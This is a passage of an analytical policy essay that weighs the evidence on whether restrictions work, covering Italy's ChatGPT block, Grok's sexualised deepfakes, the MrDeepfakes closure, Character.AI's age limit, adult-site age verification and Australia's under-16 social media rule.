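These figures show that many people looked for a way around the ban, but they are much less informative about how many found one. The searches died down within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky read this as a sign that people had succeeded, although people also stop searching when they give up. Daily figures on VPN use would settle the question, but the two economists could not get them.

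Italians also discussed the block on X. Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, collected 15,005 posts and found that the share of negative posts rose from 34% before the block to 61% during it. In a closer reading of a random sample of 750, they found 17 posts explaining how to use a VPN, 14 from people who said they were using one, and 11 advertising other chatbots. They conclude that the ban was likely ineffective, but the posts cannot really support this, because people who simply went without ChatGPT for a month had little reason to post about it.

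The best evidence that use fell comes from finance. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, used software to detect AI-written text in financial analysts' work. During the block, analysts in Italy used AI less, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. This comparison is strong because news about a company reaches both groups.

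*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same team, found that Italian firms with more exposure to the technology performed about 9% worse than those with less while the block lasted. That gap is startlingly large for a one-month block. Firms with high exposure probably differ from the rest in other ways that investors care about, so I would put much more weight on the evidence from analysts.

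Employers' rules may explain why analysts stopped using ChatGPT while so many other Italians looked for ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, which leaves evasion mostly to people on their own computers at home. Programmers could also legally switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology and stayed available throughout. *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024) uses internet censorship data to show that users had trouble connecting, but it adds little about employers' rules or legal alternatives. It also gives 11 April as the date the service returned, which is more than two weeks too early.

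A user who evades a privacy regulator's block by reaching ChatGPT through a VPN still gives OpenAI the same conversations, and must also trust the VPN's owner. Some of the people who supported the block on X worried about this. If the owner was careless or dishonest, the block left that user with less privacy than before.

### Countries where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT

Italians had only four weeks to find a workaround, and they could expect the service to return. People in China, Russia and Iran could not expect access, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there. To open an account, early users needed both an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country.

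Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT use in preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and underused others. The team had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before it existed, trained a program to tell the originals from the polished versions, and ran the program on the preprints. When they tested it on papers from before ChatGPT's release, it wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of them. Papers from restricted countries were not wrongly flagged more often in any way that would explain the results.

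By August 2023 the program flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no major public rival, use did not differ significantly between restricted and unrestricted countries. Over the whole period, to March 2024, use was 7.9 percentage points higher in restricted countries for biology and medicine, and 2.2 points higher for computing, physics and related fields.

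Language is a more likely explanation than the ban for the higher use of ChatGPT in restricted countries. Scientists who write in a second language have more use for a program that polishes English, and over 80% of the papers from restricted countries came from China. Bao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison among Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was again no lower where OpenAI withheld the service. This partly addresses the language difference, but it cannot show how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT without the restriction. OpenAI never offered it in China, so there is no earlier period to compare with.

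Some of the later use may also have involved other models. Baidu's Ernie Bot, a Chinese rival, opened to the public at the end of August 2023, and a program trained to detect ChatGPT's output might well flag a similar model's output too. But the gap had already appeared by then, so Ernie Bot cannot account for all of it.

A simple explanation is that people could buy workarounds. Sellers in restricted countries offered ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and connections through intermediaries. OpenAI kept detecting traffic from China and tightened its blocking in July 2024, after the study period. A market like this takes time to grow, so a study of a ban's first weeks will probably overstate how much the ban reduces use in the long run.

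### City bans on police facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a photograph, such as one of a suspect, with a database of known faces. San Francisco barred its police from using it in 2019, and other cities followed, partly from fear of wrongful arrests. Unlike Italy's block, these bans apply only to a city's own departments, so the software stays available and police in the next town can still use it.

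Douglas MacMillan of The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had obtained facial recognition searches from other agencies despite their cities' bans. San Francisco police had asked for at least five searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. Austin police had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force since their city's ban in 2020, and some of these appeared to identify a suspect.

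These cases show that officers sometimes get around the bans, but 18 known searches in two large cities over several years is too few to show that the bans fail. The true number could be much higher, because an officer who phones a friend in another department may leave no record. Judging how much the bans reduced searches would require knowing how many the same officers would have run without them.

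Their effect on harm is even harder to measure. By January 2025, the Post had counted only eight known wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches in the United States. With so few recorded cases, a city could easily go years without one whether or not it had a ban, so comparing cities would reveal almost nothing. Crimes are common enough to compare, but a fall in arrests after a ban could mean either that more offenders escaped or that police arrested fewer innocent people.

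### Whom a block stops

The people in these studies were mostly writing code, forecasts and scientific abstracts, and people with harmful aims may react differently to a ban. Suppose 50 of a service's 1,000 users use it to do harm. A block stops 60% of the ordinary users but only 20% of the harmful ones, who are used to making false accounts and have no employer checking their laptops. Use then falls by 58% and harm on that service by 20%. Total harm falls by less if the ten harmful users who left do harm elsewhere.

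This evidence could also understate how well a block works on other people. Chinese scientists had strong professional reasons to get ChatGPT and months to do it, so a block that barely slowed them might still stop a casual troublemaker.

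## Sexualised deepfakes after restrictions on Grok and the closure of MrDeepfakes

Restrictions on sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people, test whether limits reduce misuse more directly than Italy's block on ChatGPT did. The restricted use is itself harmful, whereas most of the people Italy cut off meant no harm. In January 2026 the social network X limited who could make images with its chatbot Grok, and then what they could make. Eight months earlier MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, had closed a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing them. Researchers counted images or posts in both cases, but they rarely repeated the same count.

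### What X restricted and what it left open

Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. People can use it privately on its website and app, or publicly by mentioning its account in a post on X, where it answers in the same thread. If someone replied to a woman's photo by asking Grok to put her in a bikini, the altered picture appeared under her post.

Users were already asking Grok for sexualised deepfakes when X introduced a feature for altering real photos on 29 December 2025 (the date given by The Independent). Two days later, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

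On 9 January (8 January according to Conger and colleagues), X limited image generation through the account to paying subscribers. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics found the paywall insulting and ineffective. On 14 January X announced that the account would also stop editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The next day, the Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the block was not yet working.

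Neither restriction covered Grok's own website and app. Hart pointed out in The Verge (*No, Grok hasn't paywalled its deepfake image feature*) that X had closed only one of several routes to the feature. The app still generated images for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, found that the website required no login and that its age check was a tick box.

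The website also produced more explicit images than the account on X ever had. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, describes images of full nudity and sexual acts, and reports that Grok could still make sexualised images of people on 20 January. Months later, WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of well-known women on the site, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

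### Five measurements that do not form a trend

Four groups measured how much of Grok's public output was sexual. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to classify images as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's images were sexualised pictures of women, or 1.8 million over nine days.

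The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, judged 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised. Its total was higher partly because it included men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children. Grok made 4.6 million images in those eleven days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so the sample implies about 23,000 sexualised images of children overall.

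*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first AI Forensics report, analysed another 20,000 images from the last week of December. An AI model classified 53% of them as showing people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar results. When AI Forensics looked again on 13 and 14 January, the share was less than 10%.

The most careful measurement came later, in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), which sampled two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and examined 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. A model flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate picture of a real person and received one. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the 50,041 examined. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture,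 so consent was likely. Excluding those lowers the figure to 2.94%.

| Source | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | Images showing someone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
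| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Images showing someone in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Conversations in which Grok met a request for an intimate image of a real person | 2.94–3.05% |

The 65% and 3% in the last column rest on definitions too different to show a fall. Suppose Grok makes three pictures of a woman: one in a swimsuit at her own request, one in a swimsuit at a stranger's request, and one fully dressed in an intimate embrace, also at a stranger's request. The first two both count as minimal attire, and the Center would count both as sexualised, since its definition included swimwear. Fontana and colleagues would leave the first out of their lower figure but could include the third, even though it shows no minimal attire.

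The denominators also differ, because three of the groups counted images while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations, which can contain several images. Every figure in the table is a share, so none of them shows how many images were made. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of posts mentioning Grok in late December were requests for an image. In Fontana and colleagues' data, only about 2.5% of conversations contained an image Grok had made. The first figure is for requests and the second is for results, but a tenfold gap suggests that image-making had become a much smaller part of what Grok did on X. The number of abusive images may therefore have fallen by more than the shares imply.

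Only the two AI Forensics figures use the same definition before and after a restriction, so they are the best evidence that something changed on X in the first half of January. But the brief gives no sample size for the second figure, and two days is a short period.

### Separating the paywall from the block

X's two restrictions on Grok came five days apart and should have had different effects. A paywall reduces the number of people who can request images, while a block on undressing people limits what the remaining users can generate. If paying users wanted the same kinds of images as everyone else, the paywall would reduce the number of sexualised images but not their share of all images, and the block would reduce that share.

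Reports from 9 January fit this account. WIRED's *X Didn't Fix Grok's 'Undressing' Problem* found far fewer undressing pictures in a public feed of Grok's images, although paying accounts could still get them. Bouchaud told the magazine that prompts and results were the same as before, "just fewer". By 13–14 January, the share had fallen, as one would expect from a filter.

A rough calculation shows how much the paywall and the filter might each have contributed. Paying users made 22% of the images before the paywall, according to AI Forensics, and virtually all of them afterwards. Suppose Grok had been making 1,000 images an hour, half of them sexualised among paying and non-paying users alike, and that nobody subscribed to get back in. The paywall would have cut sexualised images from 500 to 110. A filter that lowered their share to 10% of the remaining 220 images would have left 22. The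 paywall would have removed 390 sexualised images and the filter 88. If X had introduced the filter first, the filter would have removed 400 and the paywall only 78. The order matters because the two restrictions would mostly have stopped the same images.

The dates do not quite fit, because AI Forensics took its second measurement on 13 and 14 January and X announced the block on the 14th. X may have switched the filter on before announcing it. Alternatively, the paywall may have lowered the share because paying users requested different kinds of images. If 10% of their images and 61% of everyone else's had shown minimal attire before 9 January, removing everyone else would have cut the overall share from 50% to 10% without a filter. Bouchaud's remark to WIRED makes this unlikely, but it describes a single day. Comparing paying users' images from before and after the paywall would help settle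 the question, but the brief does not report that comparison.

There is also no comparison group, and some of the fall would probably have happened without either of X's restrictions. Grok's output had risen fourteenfold in the nine days after Musk's post, and a craze that grows so quickly may also fade quickly. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, Musk warned users on the 3rd that making illegal content with Grok would have consequences, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot on the 12th. Still, the fall came within days of the paywall, which makes it hard to believe that the restrictions had no effect.

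Fontana and colleagues' data all come from after both restrictions, so they cannot show whether either one reduced abuse. They do show that abuse continued throughout the five weeks with both in place, with a daily share that was usually in the low single digits and once slightly above 6%.

Users may also have changed what they asked for. Conger and colleagues found that after the block, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but would still dress women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Among the successful requests that Fontana and colleagues studied, only 5.2% were for swimwear, while 28.4% were for a particular costume, such as a bunny suit or a maid's uniform. This looks like displacement to another method, but nobody has published the same breakdown for December, so costumes may have been just as popular then.

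### A small group of persistent users

The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, about 4% of everyone in the sample who had Grok make an image. Most appeared only once, but the other 170 accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active users for 20.3%.

The true concentration is probably greater, because Fontana and colleagues saw only a sample of Grok's conversations and must have missed other requests from some of the users they recorded once. CIR had noticed the same pattern before the paywall. In an hour of posts on 7 January, a few prolific accounts made a substantial part of about 1,600 abusive requests. CIR found those requests by searching for keywords, so they are not a random sample.

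CIR uses this to argue for paywalls, because a paying user leaves billing details that help a company identify him and make it harder for him to return under another name after a ban. CIR concedes that X also accepts cryptocurrency, which weakens the point. By February, X had this advantage with nearly everyone who could still make images through the account, and a few outside researchers had picked out the heaviest abusers from public posts. Banning the nine most active users would have removed up to a fifth of the cases in the sample. Banning all 170 repeat users would have removed up to 56%, and X would have lost 170 subscriptions.

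The paywall itself did not do this. It kept out people who would not pay, probably the casual users, and left the committed ones in place.

### Where users could go instead

The net effect depends on how many of the missing images people made elsewhere. The most convenient alternative to Grok on X was Grok's own website, which was free, needed no account and made more explicit pictures. Outsiders can't count what people make there in private. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. But AI Forensics does not explain in its brief how it chose them, so they are weak evidence of how common such use was and don't show whether it grew after 9 January.

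An image made on the website instead of by the Grok account on X also does a different kind of harm. Fontana and colleagues say that making a sexual deepfake used to take four steps: finding a tool, uploading a picture of the victim, generating the fake in private, and publishing it somewhere. Grok on X reduced these to one public reply. According to Bouchaud, 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all of them to somebody else's post. A user who wants to humiliate a woman in front of her followers has to do more work if he starts from the website, and some users won't bother. But an image he does publish may be far more explicit than anything the account would have made. So *m*, the harm of a displaced act relative to an original one in the net-effect formula, could be well below 1 for one victim and well above 1 for another.

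Displacement to other undressing websites would be easier to detect. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted new images on the five leading sites other than X for 24 hours on 5–6 January, and they averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Conger and colleagues' estimate of 1.8 million images in nine days is equivalent to over 8,000 an hour for Grok. If 5% of that had moved to the five sites, their output would have at least doubled. Repeating Oh's count a few weeks after the restrictions would therefore have been an easy and fairly sensitive test.

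### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the end of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes was itself a replacement for Reddit's deepfakes forum, and opened a week after Reddit banned that forum. By 2023 it hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people. It closed on 5 May 2025 because, its operators said, a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn.

The House had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, and it became law on 19 May. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone, real or computer-generated, without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images when a victim reports them, but only from 19 May 2026. Nobody has confirmed that the Act led the provider to drop MrDeepfakes.

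*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied what happened next on three other sites. It treated the vote and the closure as one event because they were only a week apart. The study gives two of the sites false names to avoid advertising them. Website A is a forum whose deepfake section allows only pictures of adults who meet one of several tests of being well known. Website B lets users tag their uploads with labels such as "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". The third site is 4chan, an anonymous message board with a section for adult requests. The researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 threads there and found that 86% were requests for a sexual fake of a real person, often a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

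They used synthetic control, as the economists who studied Italy's ChatGPT block did, but with sections of a website instead of countries. They used the same site's other pornographic sections to estimate what would have happened in each deepfake section without the closure. They fitted each estimate to the deepfake section's data from November 2024 to late April 2025, then compared it with the section's actual data for another 23 weeks.

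To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the procedure on each ordinary section as if it had been the one affected. On Website A, the deepfake section diverged from its estimate more than any of the 26 other sections. If the event had no effect, the deepfake section would have had a 1 in 27 chance (0.037) of diverging the most.

| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap from the estimate | p-value |
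|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

These increases are large relative to average weekly volume over the study, which was roughly 1,500 posts in the section on Website A and roughly 10,000 in the 4chan section. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the event moved deepfake activity between platforms rather than suppressing it.

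### Growth that began too early

The study is good evidence that deepfake activity on these sites did not collapse, but much weaker evidence that the vote and the closure caused users to move there.

The biggest difficulty is that posts in Website A's deepfake section began to exceed the estimate in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law, or reacted to the UK's Online Safety Act, which required sites to assess their risks by 16 March. When they reran the analysis with that date as the start, the average gap barely changed, at 763 posts a week, but the estimate fitted the earlier months far better. They take this to mean that the result is robust, but it also means that whatever drove the growth probably started in March, when MrDeepfakes was still open.

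Better and cheaper AI tools would produce the same pattern. They make deepfakes easier to create but don't change the sections for ordinary photographs and videos, so comparing the two cannot separate a reaction to the law from progress in the technology. The Act may also have affected the ordinary sections, because it covers real intimate images too. If some users stopped posting those, the deepfake sections would look busier by comparison.

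The increase was also so large that people resuming what they used to do on MrDeepfakes could hardly account for most of it. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts containing media from 1,880 contributors over seven years, or about 130 posts a week. Website A alone gained 737 a week. It also gained 111 extra contributors a week, or more than 2,500 over the 23 weeks, which is more than MrDeepfakes had in its entire history. These comparisons may overstate the difference, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. Some of the extra contributors could be the same person returning after two months without posting, whom the study counts as new, and some could be former MrDeepfakes visitors who had never posted there. MrDeepfakes was presumably also busier at the end than on average.

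The results for the other two sites also have problems. An outage took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, so its activity was still recovering when the House voted. With only nine usable comparison sections, the test could not have given a p-value below 0.100. On Website B, only the "AI-generated" tag grew significantly, and it can cover pictures of people who do not exist. The "Fakes" and "Celebrities" tags, which are closer to real people, showed no significant change, but users may have avoided those words once a law against deepfakes was on its way.

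The study also does not measure what disappeared. The closure ended all posting on MrDeepfakes and broke up a large collection that anyone could search. Estimating the net effect would require weighing that loss against whatever moved elsewhere. Because the duty to remove images began eight months after the data end, the study tests the announcement of a law and the closure of one website, not the law in full operation.

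### Image models on people's own computers

Restricting Grok or closing a forum doesn't affect someone who runs an open-weight image model at home. Such users often rely on LoRAs, small files that adjust an image model for a particular purpose, such as drawing one actress. With the right LoRA, a user can produce pictures of her without a filter blocking the request or a record being kept.

According to Fontana and colleagues, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found that Civitai and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing AI models, hosted many models for making non-consensual images of people. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports that a LoRA can work with as few as 20 photographs of its target and needs little computer memory. Many people have at least 20 photographs of themselves on social media.

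Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 posts written between June and November 2025 in a 4chan community devoted to sexual deepfakes. The community's guides linked to 156 LoRAs of 141 famous women and none of men. One poster claimed to have made LoRAs of every girl he knew.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. Mentions of models, LoRAs and similar resources in the 4chan community rose briefly in July and August, which Medeiros and colleagues interpret as possible displacement from Civitai. Their data begin on 9 June, so they cannot compare this rise with the level before the ban, and the two-month delay is hard to explain. Individual posts are more informative. One user complained in July that the community had had to make new LoRAs privately since the ban, and that he could not find any for two of the celebrities he wanted. He now had to look through file-sharing links instead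 of searching Civitai.

Lack of skill is also an obstacle. Of 17,702 requests for an image in the community, only 62 received one in reply. The software that classified the posts missed some cases, but the contrast with Grok, which answered strangers automatically and for free, is still very large. Members who wanted pictures often had to learn to make them. Among 172 named users who posted fakes, 71 had first appeared in another role. Before posting fakes, 40 of those 71 had dealt with someone who taught or shared tools. This may be because teaching creates new offenders, or because people who are about to start ask for help. More than 95% of the posts were anonymous, so the named users may not be typical.

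Even in this community, Grok, a hosted service, made up 12.9% of the mentions of AI models, slightly more than the open-weight Stable Diffusion at 11.7%, and this was before X introduced its editing feature. People who knew where to find unrestricted models still talked about Grok, presumably because it was easier to use. Restricting hosted models can therefore still have some effect, though less against people willing to learn to use downloadable ones.

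Casual users are more likely to turn to commercial "nudify" apps, which require no skill. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments on six Reddit forums about AI pornography that mentioned at least one of 54 such apps. Two-thirds contained referral links, which typically earn the poster free credits when someone signs up. Mentions of the most popular app fell sharply after October 2025, when its operator reserved the right to cancel rewards and remove credits. Some of its users moved to rival apps. The study counted mentions of apps, so it doesn't measure how many images people made.

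The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers few of these people. It applies to those who publish the images and the platforms that host them, but not to people who write guides, train LoRAs, request pictures or advertise apps. Members of the 4chan community mostly dismissed the law, but some experienced members said they had moved their more extreme pictures to private groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app, because they believed the law did not cover sharing there. Fewer strangers see a picture in a private group, but the victim is also less likely to find out about it and report it, and researchers who count public posts will miss it.

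## Age limits on chatbots, social media and adult sites

On 25 November 2025 Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters that other users have created, stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. The company wanted to protect the teenagers who lost access, whereas X limited Grok to protect other people from Grok's users. If the teenagers moved to another chatbot, they still faced the risk. Nobody appears to have measured how many did so. Researchers have studied age limits on adult sites and social media much more closely, and those results give some idea of what to expect.

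### How Character.AI identifies minors

Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company announced the ban on 29 October. It immediately limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit over the following weeks. The company cited questions from regulators. It also faced several lawsuits, including one over a 14-year-old who died by suicide minutes after talking to one of its characters.

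Character.AI uses software to estimate a user's age from login information and activity on the site. If the software predicts that someone is under 18, the company moves the account to a restricted version. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that an adult moved there by mistake can send a selfie to Persona, an outside company that checks identities. If the selfie does not confirm that the user is an adult, Persona asks for a government ID.

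The appeal matters because even good software will mistake many adults for minors. Suppose a service has a million users, including 100,000 minors, and its software catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would move 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people moved would be adults. It would also miss the other 10,000 minors. Setting the software to flag only clearer cases would spare some adults but miss more minors.

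Character.AI offered teenagers "Stories", a form of interactive fiction, in place of the chats. A TechCrunch report, *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat*, describes Stories as less psychologically risky than the chatbots, which hold open-ended conversations and can message a user unprompted.

How well Stories can replace the chats depends on what teenagers wanted from them. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied discussions among 4,172 members of Character.AI's official community on Discord, a group-chat service, in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*. Half of these very active users were aged 13 to 17. Some were inventing characters and plots, which Stories might partly satisfy. Others used the characters to calm themselves down or work out who they were, and they had more reason to look for another chatbot. The study covers enthusiasts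 and doesn't compare them before and after the limit, so we can't use it to estimate how many left.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, called the limit a good first step. But she told Nolan that the company had not addressed how suddenly losing a character might affect young people emotionally dependent on it. One self-described teenager wrote on Reddit that they were "so mad about the ban but also so happy", and hoped their addiction might finally be over. A few comments like this are not enough to tell which reaction was more common.

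### What the traffic figures can and cannot show

No published study seems to have followed the teenagers who lost access, so there is no good evidence on whether they felt better or worse afterwards, or on what they used instead.

Website traffic is the closest measure of use. DemandSage, which compiles internet statistics, gives estimates from the analytics company Similarweb of 185.5 million visits in October 2025, 181.2 million in November, 191.2 million in December and 194.4 million in January. The total fell in November only because the month is a day shorter than October. Visits per day rose slightly, from 5.98 million to 6.04 million.

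These figures cover all ages, so visits by minors could have fallen sharply without it showing in the total. If minors made 10% of October's visits and all of them left, adult visits would have had to grow by 16% by January to produce the recorded total. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that many minors kept visiting, either to use Stories or because the software misclassified them as adults. If minors made only 2% of the visits, their departure would have been too small to notice in the total.

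On the day the limit took effect, only accounts in the United States were being asked to verify their age, according to PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025). Character.AI could have learned much more about the limit's effects from this natural experiment by comparing young users in the United States with those in countries without the checks.

The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, but this doesn't show that the age limit drove many users away. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company attributed its troubles to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It also said in court filings that the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). The service stayed open while the company looked for a buyer.

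OpenAI lets teenagers keep using ChatGPT, but gives users who are probably minors a version with extra safeguards. *Our approach to age prediction* lists some of the signs its software uses to estimate age, such as when someone is usually active and how long the account has existed. Teenagers who can still use the chatbot have less reason to leave it. Those who leave Character.AI for the restricted ChatGPT may be safer than before, but those who find a companion app with no age check and little moderation may be worse off.

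### What happened to each 100 hours on adult sites

Twenty-five US states have brought in laws since 2023 that require adult websites to verify their visitors' ages. Pornhub and some other leading sites responded by blocking everyone in those states, including adults, while other sites ignored the laws.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, studied what people did next, using data that followed individuals' browsing over time. Total time on adult sites fell by roughly 10%. They divided every 100 hours that people had spent on the top sites before the restrictions as follows:

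| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| Continued on the restricted sites through a VPN | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones | 10 |
| Left adult sites altogether | 10 |

This is the clearest real example of the difference between a restriction's effect on one service and its net effect. Of 100 hours, 50 were spent on sites that ignored the law, so the restrictions could affect only the other 50. Users circumvented the restrictions with VPNs for 30 of those hours. The restrictions removed the remaining 20 hours from the restricted sites, but 10 of those moved to unrestricted sites, a displacement rate of 50%. The net reduction was 10 hours.

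A restricted site that counted visitors by location would record almost none from these states, because its VPN users would appear to be elsewhere. Actual use of the restricted sites had fallen by 40% (from 50 hours to 30), and use of all the sites had fallen by 10%. All three figures are correct, but only the last accounts for both the VPNs and the rival sites.

In the net-effect formula, the gain is 20 − *m* × 10, which falls to zero if an hour on an unrestricted site does twice as much harm as an hour on a restricted one (*m* = 2). A site that ignores age laws may also be careless about other things, such as whether the people in its videos agreed to appear. That would raise *m* above 1, though we cannot tell from the browsing data by how much.

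The study's biggest limitation as evidence about a law meant to protect children is that the sites blocked adults too, so the 10% fall covers viewers of all ages. Minors' viewing might have fallen more, since they may find it harder to pay for a VPN, or less if they are better at finding free ones. Time is also a crude measure of harm to minors, because a ten-year-old's first few minutes on an adult site may matter more than several hours for a seventeen-year-old. Some of the 10 hours no longer spent on adult sites may also have gone to pornography on social media or sexual conversations with chatbots, which would make the real reduction smaller.

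### Why searches exaggerate the switching

An earlier study of the same laws, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), used Google searches instead of browsing records. It used synthetic control to compare states that had the laws with states that did not. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest compliant site were 51% lower than the estimated level without the laws. Searches for the largest non-compliant site were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher. The team preregistered its method, and the results held under many other reasonable choices of model.

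The 51% fall in searches for the compliant site and the 48.1% rise for the non-compliant site are each relative to that site's own starting total, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the overall change. If both sites began with 1,000 searches, the compliant site lost 510 and the other gained 481, so displacement was about 94%. If the non-compliant site began with only 500, it gained about 240 and displacement was 47%. Lang and colleagues think the laws probably reduced total consumption.

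Google's data combine searches by people of all ages in a state, so this study can't isolate minors either. In principle, the whole fall could have come from adults. Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits. Regular visitors may type a site's address or use a bookmark, but people looking for a replacement usually have to search for one. Somebody who searches for Pornhub after a block may only want to know why it has stopped working. If people turn on a VPN, their searches may be missing from their state's figures because Google may record them as coming from another place.

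Lang and colleagues checked their measure against Similarweb's traffic estimates and found that searches and visits rose and fell together between 2020 and 2025. This suggests that searches are a reasonable guide to visits in ordinary months, but they could easily stop tracking visits just after a block, when many people search for explanations and alternatives.

The browsing study suggests that it did, at least in part. Its figures imply that time spent on compliant sites fell by 40%, fairly close to the 51% fall in searches, but that time on non-compliant sites rose by only 20% (from 50 hours to 60), compared with a 48.1% rise in searches. Some of this gap may arise because Lang and colleagues followed one non-compliant site, which could have gained more than the rest. Where the two studies differ, the browsing study is more trustworthy because it recorded what people did.

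Search data can, by contrast, understate VPN use, because a person can search for a VPN once and then use it every day. Searches for VPNs rose by less than a quarter, yet VPNs preserved 60% of the time people had spent on the restricted sites. A modest or brief rise in VPN searches, like the one during Italy's ChatGPT block, could therefore still accompany a great deal of evasion.

### Australia's rule for under-16s

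Australia's rule is better evidence about minors because it applies only to them. Since 10 December 2025, social media companies have had to take reasonable steps to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. The regulator considers ten large services covered, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. Children may still watch without an account where a service allows it, and neither they nor their parents face a penalty if the child keeps an account.

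The first results are in the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026). The Commissioner also enforces the rule, but researchers at Stanford helped design the evaluation and reviewed the report. The evaluation began with a survey of 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and a parent of each, shortly before the rule took effect. About 1,000 of these families answered again in March and April 2026. The results below compare answers from the two surveys for the same 803 children, all still under 16 at the second survey.

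| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the rule | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online games daily | 26.4% | 29.0% |

Account ownership fell by about a fifth, but use fell by only about a twentieth, mainly because many children kept using the platforms without an account. About 13% of the children had an account before the rule and none afterwards. Most of them (10% of all the children) still used at least one restricted platform, and the other 3% had stopped. Another 5% had no account before the rule but had one afterwards. Children also said they used social media about as often as before.

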